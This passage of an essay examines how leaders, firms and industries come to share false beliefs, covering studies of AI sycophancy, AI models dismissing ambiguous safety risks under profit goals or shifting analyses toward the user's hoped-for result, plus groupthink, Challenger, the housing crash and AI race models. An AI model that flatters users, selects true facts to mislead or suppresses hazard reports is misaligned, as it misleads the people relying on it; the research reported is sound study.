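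Each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so she becomes 99% sure of the false answer once she has seen twelve more pieces for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happens within 100 rounds. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, it happens in half of conversations, because she becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice early on. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and found a significant increase in such cases even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds. They cite an estimate that leading AI models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

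Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which facts to report. Each round it has two pieces of evidence, and each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If the user voices the false opinion, both pieces contradict her only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64% of such rounds, the chatbot can give her a true fact that favours her false belief, while an impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. A subordinate who never lies to his boss but chooses carefully what to mention could mislead her in the same way.

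Warning the user also helped. Chandra and colleagues simulated a second user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was. She became certain of something false far less often, and she could detect a very sycophantic chatbot. But false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. The warned user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented evidence, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary facts.

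United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", which overstates the result. Even the worst chatbot in the simulations misled only half of the users. Those users had no other source of information and never checked anything, whereas a chief executive sees sales figures and talks to customers. A reader of the essay on yes-men similarly argues that hard data on profit and growth keep executives in touch with reality. Another reader replies that powerful people can change their surroundings to fit their beliefs, because others will hide whatever doesn't fit.

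According to the same United Nations University article, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated it a better adviser than the model that didn't flatter them, and no less objective. The conflicts were personal, so the results may not apply to business decisions. But a leader who picks her AI tools by how useful they feel could easily pick a flattering one.

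### Profit goals and leading questions

Companies also use AI models to read documents and decide what deserves a manager's attention, so bad news has to get past the model too. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a company's stated goals affect what gets through. It gave eight AI models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and showed them three documents, one at a time. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the company's safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board. The other two also combined a possible danger with an expert's reassurance.

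Some models received only a job description and the company's policies. Others received added instructions that their main objective was to maximise profit, and that they should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones. Across 3,600 trials, the share of responses that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points with this short addition, and the share that recommended informing the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. When the instructions also spelled out the consequences of missing a real hazard, that share was 66.0%.

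The models' written reasoning mentioned the risk more than 99% of the time under every set of instructions, so they had not overlooked it. But the profit goal changed how they used financial arguments. The share of responses arguing that acting would save money (for example, because an accident costs more than an investigation) fell from 56% without the profit goal to 46% with it, while the share using money as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. With the profit goal, the models also rated the same incidents as less severe.

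So compares this to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning in people. He argues that the models were not just following their user's instruction to put profit first, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first changed almost nothing (0.6 points), whereas even a request for "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points. But the models may already have been putting safety first, in which case the safety instruction told them nothing new.

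The effect varied widely between models. It was about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and close to zero for the models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The study covered only eight models, all now old, which makes it weak evidence of what a company would find today. In So's tests of especially clear dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm whatever its goal. The effect seems to be limited to ambiguous cases, but those are also where human managers have the most room to slant a report.

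A leader can cause a similar distortion just by asking a leading question. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They set the mergers to raise prices by about 4.2% on average by the end of the period, then asked 14 AI models to analyse the data. Some prompts asked what effect mergers had on prices, while others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices".

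Although the data were the same each time, many models' estimates shifted towards the result the user wanted, and the models that were most accurate when asked neutrally often shifted the most. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much smaller estimates of the effect when the user hoped to find none. The same pattern appeared when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

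A user who writes "I want to show" may be asking for a one-sided case, and a good assistant might reasonably supply one. Allen and Peterson answer that the assistant could choose sympathetic wording without changing the numbers. An executive who receives the analysis probably won't remember how her staff phrased the request, and will take the result as a finding.

Allen and Peterson suggest that capable models shift more because they can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and are better at inferring what a user wants. The same could be true of capable subordinates. But So found in a small follow-up test that the effect of the profit goal on o4-mini nearly disappeared when he set the model to reason for longer. The two results come from different tasks and models, so it is too early to say whether better models will make this problem larger or smaller.

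### Executives who ask AI for advice

Few experiments have tested AI advice on executives. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described one in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and predicted what it would be a month later. Some then discussed the question with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

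People who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and made better revised forecasts. But everyone forecast the same company's share price, and the optimists would have done better in a month when it soared. The result may also have come from ChatGPT extending a rising trend, or from people trusting its answer too much because it was so detailed, rather than from flattery.

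Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, has a theory about why his peers overrate AI. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'...*, quotes a post in which Levie wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are far from "the last mile of work". He says they try a tool, see it produce a contract, and don't consider the next 10 or 20 things someone has to do before the contract is usable, such as checking every term.

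Levie gives no data for this opinion. The headline connects it to layoffs, but he doesn't mention them in any of the remarks that Angelo quotes. "Psychosis" is the wrong word for ordinary overconfidence, since it is the medical term for a break with reality. Levie's explanation is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on sycophancy. An executive who sees only demonstrations has a biased sample, even if every demonstration is honest. He recommends that chief executives use AI "a *ton*", which might well teach them where it fails. His company sells AI tools, so he has a commercial interest in that advice.

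### What an AI adviser could find that staff hide

De Freitas and colleagues point out that an AI model will give a pattern of complaints about a favourite feature the same priority as a pattern of praise. The manager who championed the feature probably would not, because unlike the model, a manager may want a promotion or have a bad decision to defend.

An AI model can also read the original notes, so fewer people have a chance to soften them. In the earlier example, 33% of bad news got through five human ranks. The models in So's experiment recommended telling the board about an ambiguous danger 74.4% of the time without a profit goal and 60.5% of the time with one. The comparison is loose, because the 33% comes from an invented example and the experiment used three fictional documents. But it suggests that a moderately biased reader with direct access could pass more bad news to a leader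 than a long chain of fairly honest managers.

Staff may also be more candid with software than with their superiors. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people told an AI system ideas they would not have raised in a meeting. This advantage can disappear when a group that includes the boss then discusses those ideas and everyone watches her reaction.

An AI model has no career to protect, but it can still learn to tell people what they want to hear if they reward answers they like and can't check whether those answers are true. Prendergast's boss trains her engineer in much the same way. One difference is that developers can change how they train a model. Allen and Peterson suggest training models to keep their conclusions stable when a user hints at the answer she wants. A company can also test a model for bias thousands of times before relying on it, which it can't do with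 a vice-president.

Once staff know that an AI model reads their notes and reports on them to the chief executive, they have a reason to write more carefully, and some bad news may never be written down.

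## How a whole company comes to share a false belief

When staff hide bad news from their boss, the boss can still learn it from an employee willing to speak up. A company is in deeper trouble when everyone has seen the warning but nobody believes it, because then no employee can correct the leader. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even if nobody keeps secrets or punishes disagreement.

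### When one person's denial makes the truth worse for others

In the model, a team works on a project and everyone sees the same news about it, good or bad. Each person either accepts bad news or explains it away, perhaps without noticing, and then decides whether to keep working. The results come later and depend on both her own work and her colleagues'. While she waits, she enjoys or dreads the result she expects.

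Suppose that good news is 80% likely. If everyone carries on with the project, each person gains 10 units after good news and loses 10 after bad news. A fifth of that gain or loss depends on her own work and four-fifths on her colleagues'. Carrying on also takes 1 unit of effort. If she stops, she avoids that effort and neither gains nor loses her own fifth. Anticipating a result matters a quarter as much to her as the result itself.

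Now bad news arrives. If her colleagues accept it, they stop work. She would then lose 3 units by denying it (1 of effort and 2 of damage from her own work) and get only 2.5 units of pleasure from looking forward to a gain of 10, so she is better off accepting it too.

If her colleagues deny the news, they carry on, and she will lose 8 units from their work whatever she does. If she accepts the truth, she now dreads that loss, which feels like losing another 2. Denial still leaves her 3 units worse off, but it replaces the dread with hope. She knows that people in her company, herself included, overlook bad news, so she is only 80% sure that all is well. She therefore expects to gain 6 units (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), and that hope feels like gaining 1.5. Going from −2 to 1.5 is an improvement of 3.5, which is more than the 3 she loses through denial, so she denies the news too.

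The same people with the same news could therefore all face the facts or all deny them, and in either case nobody would want to be the exception. They lose nothing if they all face the facts, but if they all deny them, each gets 1.5 units' worth of hope and then loses 11 units.

Bénabou's condition for this is

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

where q is the chance of good news, H and L are what the project is worth to each person after good and bad news, and a is the share that depends on her own work. The right side is the harm her colleagues do her by carrying on, which she has to dread if she accepts the truth. The left side is the hope that deniers lose because they can't fully trust their own optimism. Here 4 is less than 8, so denial can spread. How much people care about anticipation matters too. In this example, both outcomes are stable only if looking forward to a result is worth between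 about 21% and 30% of the result. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it everyone denies them.

If the same person worked alone, she would bear all the damage. Denial would do her 11 units of harm and still bring only 2.5 units of pleasure, so she would be a realist.

Denial stops being contagious if persistence helps other people. Suppose that after bad news each person would still gain 2 units from the project if everyone carried on, and lose 1 unit to the effort. A realist would stop, because her own work brings her only 0.4. Shared optimism would keep everyone working and leave each person 1 unit better off. It also makes the bad news less frightening, which gives each person less reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this group morale. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, found something similar in a laboratory experiment that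 used easy and hard quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence. Overconfident people worked harder and left less of the work to their teammates, and their teams earned more. Bénabou suggests that the optimism that helps people start a company can become dangerous once the company takes on projects that could do serious damage.

Leaders have the most influence in this model. A worker can lose her job and savings if her manager persists with a bad plan, while the manager loses little if a worker tries too hard. The manager's attitude to bad news therefore strongly affects the worker's, while hers barely affects his. A manager who privately knows the truth but carries on anyway could have the same effect as a deluded one, because the worker fears his actions rather than his beliefs.

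Bénabou expects the worst delusions where a new and complex technology usually brings gains but occasionally disaster, and where people can't easily leave. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point before the collapse. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares. An employee who fears a global catastrophe depends even more on her colleagues' decisions, because resigning wouldn't protect her from it.

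Denying bad news also hurts a team in good times, because its members never quite trust good news. Averaged over good and bad times, each person in the example is 2.7 units worse off than in a team of realists, so the team would be wise to protect dissenters in advance. But once the work can't be undone, a warning only makes waiting for the outcome less pleasant, and the same people would rather not hear it.

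Bénabou supports the model with case studies of failures, which can't show that denial spread the way he describes. Beliefs can also spread by honest inference. In two laboratory market experiments, Seybert and Bloomfield (2009, *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*) found that people bet heavily on outcomes they wanted, and that others took the large bets as a sign of good information. Similarly, an engineer who sees colleagues turn down outside offers may conclude that they know the product is good, when they only hope so.

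### Janis's groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous in 1972 with a book on American foreign policy. He argued that the advisers behind failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba cared so much about agreeing that they stopped testing their plans. The eight symptoms he listed include a feeling of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information away from the group.

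The advisers in Janis's account may stay silent while privately disagreeing, whereas the team members in Bénabou's have persuaded themselves of the shared belief. Bénabou argues that if people were only conforming, they would act on their real opinions when nobody was watching. He also points out that leaders have ignored warnings given in confidence, with no audience to impress, such as an Enron vice-president's memo to the company's chairman, Ken Lay.

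Experiments have given Janis's theory little support. Matie Flowers reported in 1977 that teams whose leader pushed his own view came up with fewer solutions, but that close-knit teams did no worse than others. James Esser's 1998 review also found better evidence for the effects of domineering leaders than for those of cohesion, which was central to the theory. The historical evidence is weaker than it once was, too. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, and Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using records released after Janis wrote, that political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions better than groupthink did. The experiments hardly test Bénabou's model, because students who like each other don't have their fortunes tied together as employees who hold stock in the same company do.

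### Hiring people who already agree

A company can also come to share a belief without anyone changing their mind. The economist Eric Van den Steen showed in 2005 how a manager with a strong vision attracts employees who already share it. They expect to like his decisions, and he can trust them to make the choices he would make. Disagreement harms a firm, so this sorting can be good management. But the sorting works equally well whether the vision is right or wrong. In 2010, Van den Steen added that colleagues' beliefs also converge because they learn from the same experiences.

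*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 essay from an online forum, applies this idea to AI. It describes a hypothetical company that must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. For shareholders who care only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so they would prefer a 10% chance of losing everything to a certain loss of 20%. Nearly every employee would rather lose the market share, but the essay lists ways the company could still take the gamble.

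A company can come to share a false belief by hiring people who underestimate a danger. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and equal numbers of candidates estimate it at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 19%. Their average is correct, but if only those who think the risk is below 8% take the job, the staff's average estimate will be 3%. A company can also miss a danger by dividing up information. If a person needs three facts to recognise the danger and three separate teams each know one, nobody recognises it.

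Other mechanisms on the list leave people's beliefs accurate. Directors may feel a legal duty to shareholders. The company may choose people who are too shy to object, or promote those who help its revenue. An employee may decide that objecting is pointless if she expects to lose her job for it and be replaced by someone who will comply. These employees already know the truth and need help acting together, while employees who joined because they underestimated the danger need better evidence.

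The essay uses the list only to show that such a company could exist, and doesn't claim that these are the most important forces in real companies. None of the mechanisms requires anyone to plot, since companies may just keep whatever habits helped them grow. The overall effect inside AI companies might even favour responsible behaviour.

One commenter, who appears to work at OpenAI, calls selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who do join often leave under stress. The commenter thinks that keeping teams apart has probably mattered little so far, and that people are rarely fired for their worries. The commenter also guesses that the vast majority of the staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and says that the company has roughly doubled in size every year. This is one person's impression, but such fast growth would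 make hiring very important. Suppose that half of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, but only a fifth of its recruits are. The company doubles in size every year, and each year 20% of the worried staff leave, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, only 21% of the staff will be worried. If the worried staff left at the same 10% rate as the others, the figure would still be 23%, so nearly all of the change comes from hiring.

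### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, Feynman wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

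The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that record was too short to settle the question. Other rockets had a longer record, in which a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24. The officer thought great care might bring the rate down to around 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

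In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to accept the faulty joint. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the joint's rubber rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They looked for a cause, calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal the joint, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When erosion appeared again, it fell within limits they had already accepted, and when it got worse, they found reasons to widen the limits. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Each decision went through the official reviews, and in her account the people involved followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

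Small steps like these compound quickly. If an AI company accepted each new model as long as it broke safety rules at most 50% more often than the last one, the sixth new model could break them about 11 times as often as the original (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the expected cold. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the evidence was weak, since rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the advice.

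Better use of the data would have helped the engineers. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

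Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the evening before it. Engineers had helped to make erosion seem normal, but by then some of them were frightened, and one had warned in a memo six months earlier that people could die. The managers who overruled them also had an important customer on the call.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

After a disaster, it is hard to tell whether insiders believed what they said. When American house prices crashed after 2006, many people assumed the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had seen the crash coming and sold the securities anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by checking public records of what such bankers had done with their own homes.

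The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on these securities. They compared them with 400 analysts at similar financial firms who covered companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash might still have sold bad mortgages at work to earn a bonus, but she would have had no reason to buy a second house just before its price fell. She would have sold her spare property or at least stopped buying, while a manager who believed in the housing market would have carried on.

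In 2005 the mortgage managers were still buying additional homes or moving to more expensive ones, at a rate of 12 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The managers also did not sell early. Between 2000 and 2010, all three groups would have done better keeping the homes they started with than they did by buying and selling, and the mortgage managers' shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'.

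Managers whose firms issued the securities did worse with their own homes than managers whose firms bought them. If the issuers' managers had known what was coming, they should have done better. The managers also seem to have expected their high pay to last. The average income of those who bought homes rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, but the later buyers were no more cautious about how much they spent relative to income.

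Bénabou mentions similar evidence from the bank Bear Stearns, whose employees still owned 30% of its shares on its last day. But people may keep their employer's shares out of loyalty, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes.

Their results are evidence that these managers weren't cynical, but they don't show why the managers were wrong. It may have been an honest error, since even someone who weighed all the evidence fairly might have missed the crash. People who were optimistic about housing may also have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. The study doesn't show that the managers caught their optimism from each other. It also provides little evidence of what they thought about the riskiest borrowers, who lived in other neighbourhoods. Some managers may have made investments that would pay off in a crash but wouldn't appear in property records.

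More senior people may have known more. Akin, Maryn and Peydro (2020), in *Anticipating the financial crisis*, found that banks did worse in the crisis if their five top executives had sold more of their own shares before mid-2006. Sales by other officers and by independent directors did not reliably predict bank performance. At banks with more exposure to property, a one standard deviation increase in sales by the top five was associated with returns about 13 percentage points lower. The executives who sold did not make their banks any safer, and Akin and colleagues conclude that these executives knew the risks were excessive.

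*Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Cziraki, 2018) also found that insiders' trades in 2006 predicted how their banks' shares would perform. But insiders at banks with high exposure to housing began to trade differently from those at banks with low exposure only in mid-2006, when house prices first fell. They may have reacted quickly to bad news without foreseeing it, and some executives could have thought their bank's shares were overpriced without expecting a national collapse. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz reported in 2011 that bank chief executives had not cut their shareholdings ahead of the crisis and lost large sums. The evidence for sincere belief is therefore better for the middle ranks than for the top.

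### A similar test for AI companies

Whether employees of AI companies sell their shares can't show whether they expect human extinction. Suppose an employee owns $1 million of shares and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Otherwise, she expects the shares to double in value. If she sells and everyone dies, the cash is worthless too, so she has to consider only the futures in which she survives. In those futures the shares are worth twice as much as the cash, so she keeps them, as would a colleague who thinks the risk is zero. The mortgage managers, by contrast, would have lived through the crash, so they could have protected themselves by selling their houses.

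Share sales could still show whether staff believe their company's growth forecasts, or whether they expect an accident that would ruin the company but not the world. Researchers would need a comparison group, such as engineers of similar age and wealth at other technology companies that pay in shares. Other choices staff make could reveal other beliefs, though staff could also make each choice for reasons unrelated to those beliefs.

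| What staff do | What it might reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sell as many shares as they can | Doubts about the company's prospects | Selling is sensible for anyone with most of their wealth in one company, and tax and limits on trading affect the timing |
| Save little for old age | A belief that AI will soon change or end ordinary life | People who expect disaster and people who expect great abundance may both save less |
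| Resign and give up shares | A belief that the work is harmful | Some worried people stay because they hope to make the work safer, and others resign from exhaustion |
| Refuse to let the company's AI agents use their own email and bank accounts | Distrust of current products | It says little about their view of future models |

Outsiders can observe resignations more easily than savings, and resigning can be expensive. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI. But if the most worried people leave, researchers who study only the remaining staff will find sincere optimism and may mistake it for evidence that the company changed people's minds. To avoid this, they would need to track everyone who worked there on a certain date, including those who later left.

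A company could get closer to the mortgage test by asking staff for anonymous forecasts of events it can check within a year, such as the number of serious security failures, and paying for accuracy. If the forecasts were much gloomier than the company's public statements, the staff would probably not believe those statements. If the forecasts were just as optimistic and turned out to be wrong, the staff would have been sincerely mistaken.

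## How competition favours the least worried developer

An industry can take too many risks even if nobody in it reasons badly. People who examine the same risky project will disagree about it, and the most optimistic are the most likely to go ahead. Competition then pressures the others to follow.

### Why people overrate the plan they choose

People can become overoptimistic without wishful thinking. The economist Eric Van den Steen points out in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) that someone who tries to pick the plan most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances she has overestimated than one whose chances she has underestimated.

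Suppose a founder compares five methods for making an AI system safe, each with a 40% chance of working. Her estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and are typically off by 10 percentage points. She picks the method she rates highest, so the estimate she acts on tends to be too high. On average, she will think that method has a 52% chance of working, or 46% if she compares only two methods.

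The error grows when people know less. If her estimates were typically off by 20 points, she would rate her favourite of the five at about 63%. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler discusses his research with two colleagues, which found that people were more likely to overrate their choice when they were less sure what each option was worth.

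A founder who knows about this effect can correct for it by lowering her estimate of whatever option she has chosen. But in Van den Steen's theory, people start with different beliefs and each trusts her own, so each founder expects her rivals to be disappointed.

Starting beliefs also affect what people learn from results. Suppose a good safety method passes a demanding test 70% of the time and a bad one passes 20% of the time. A founder is 90% sure that her method is good, while an outsider is 50% sure. If the method fails, by the rules of probability the founder should still be 77% sure it is good, so she will conclude that she was probably unlucky. The outsider should now be only 27% sure, and from outside, the founder looks like she is protecting her self-image. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that people who reason correctly in this way will credit their successes to skill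 and blame their failures on luck more than an outsider would, and that this hinders learning.

More information may not reduce overconfidence. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, argues that people give extra weight to information whose precision they overestimate. This makes them too sure of their conclusions, and this tends to get worse as they gather more data.

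If several developers each choose the safety method that looks best to them, each will probably think their own company is the safest, though at most one can be right unless there is a tie.

### Entering a crowded market

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether this kind of confidence draws too many people into a market. Participants decided independently whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. If there was room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The gains and losses cancelled out with nine entrants, and with any more the entrants lost money as a group.

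The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on performance on puzzles or trivia in others. More people entered when it depended on skill. The difference was larger in sessions where the researchers had told people during recruitment that skill would matter. Volunteers for those sessions tended to think they were good at quizzes, but they overlooked that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this *reference group neglect*. Participants predicted the number of entrants fairly well, and many entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money.

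Real founders show a similar gap. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported in 1988 that 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% put the chance for a business like theirs that high.

Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry comes from people's liking for uncertain gambles in fields where they feel competent, rather than from overconfidence. Their experiment supported this, although it also found reference group neglect. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. It isn't clear what this predicts for AI. The difficulty and expense of building the most capable models should deter entrants, but the task may look easier to researchers who have already done it.

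When too many firms enter an ordinary market, they bear most of the losses themselves. But if a product could harm everyone, each new entrant also adds another chance that someone will misjudge the danger.

### One optimist is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. They assume that all members want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether the step would help. If each member acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step in too many cases, because one member who overrates it is enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

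Suppose that five developers could each release a certain kind of AI model, and that releasing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer will therefore favour release only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is that probability and N is the number of developers, the chance that at least one favours release is

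1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of five developers is right 84% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 58%. The chance rises to 82% with ten developers and 97% with twenty. The average estimate is still correct, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which among five developers is typically 1.16 above the truth.

Selfishness makes this worse. If each developer would also gain 0.5 units for her own company, she would release the model whenever her estimate was above −0.5. Each would then release it 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one did would be 84%.

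These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar tests, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, however many developers there were. If five developers shared half of the variation in their errors, it would be about 41%. Shared errors reduce the curse, but they also make it less reassuring when all the developers agree that a model is safe.

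Sharing the decision helps when errors are independent. The five developers would release the harmful model only 3% of the time if they followed a majority vote, and about 1% of the time if they acted on the average of their estimates. Developers who can't communicate could each require a higher estimate before releasing. For four developers, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if her estimate is at least 1, assuming that projects are as likely to be good as bad and that their values vary as much as the errors do. Using this threshold would reduce the chance of a harmful release in this example from 50% to 9%.

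A vote can be skewed if it includes only those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to act only because they judged the project to be a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, if 16% of researchers wrongly favour building a harmful system and only they start companies, the companies will vote unanimously to build it.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If a release would be worth +1 and each of five developers had a veto, at least one would block it 58% of the time. An AI treaty that every government had to approve could fail for this reason, even if they all wanted what was best for the world.

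Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam war was going, most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from an online forum, argues that acting alone has usually done far more good than harm. People already face many pressures to conform, including punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things.

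Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the unilateralist's curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference. This reply does little to justify AI developers who act alone, because a company that releases a powerful model early usually gains customers and investors, whereas Ellsberg faced criminal charges for leaking the Pentagon Papers. The forum essay also accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

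### Racing when everyone sees the danger

In the unilateralist's curse, developers go ahead because they misjudge a danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which every team judges the danger correctly and takes the risk anyway.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

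A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its "enmity" towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, when a rival would otherwise have won, is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

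s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to have a chance of winning, while strong teams can be careful and still have a chance. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, but it cuts safety when the next team is close behind. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

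| Range of capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

The race is safer when capability matters more than skimping on precautions and when the teams mind less about losing. It is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, although at low μ and low enmity it can be safer than teams knowing only their own. AI companies publish their models' test scores, which brings them closer to the last column. But secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement to slow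 down would need.

Extra teams usually raise the risk too. The exception is the middle of the last row, where the risk falls from 2% to 0.5%. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster happens only if a weak team wins, and a weak team seldom beats four others if capability varies widely.

The percentages depend on several strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, safety always slows a team down, but some real precautions also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas in reality several companies release similar AI models within months of each other. The teams choose how much safety to adopt without a regulator or a binding agreement. If precautions didn't slow teams down, or if teams didn't mind losing, they would have no reason to cut safety.

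Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that misjudge the danger, but their model is easy to extend to them. In the first row of the table, two teams don't know their capabilities. Suppose one of them thinks cutting safety is only 80% as dangerous as it really is, and each team correctly anticipates what the other will do. The optimistic team reduces its safety from 0.50 to 0.38. The other team knows the true danger but reduces its safety to 0.46 to keep up. The optimistic team now wins 58% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 59%. If both teams made the same mistake, the chance of disaster would rise to 75%.

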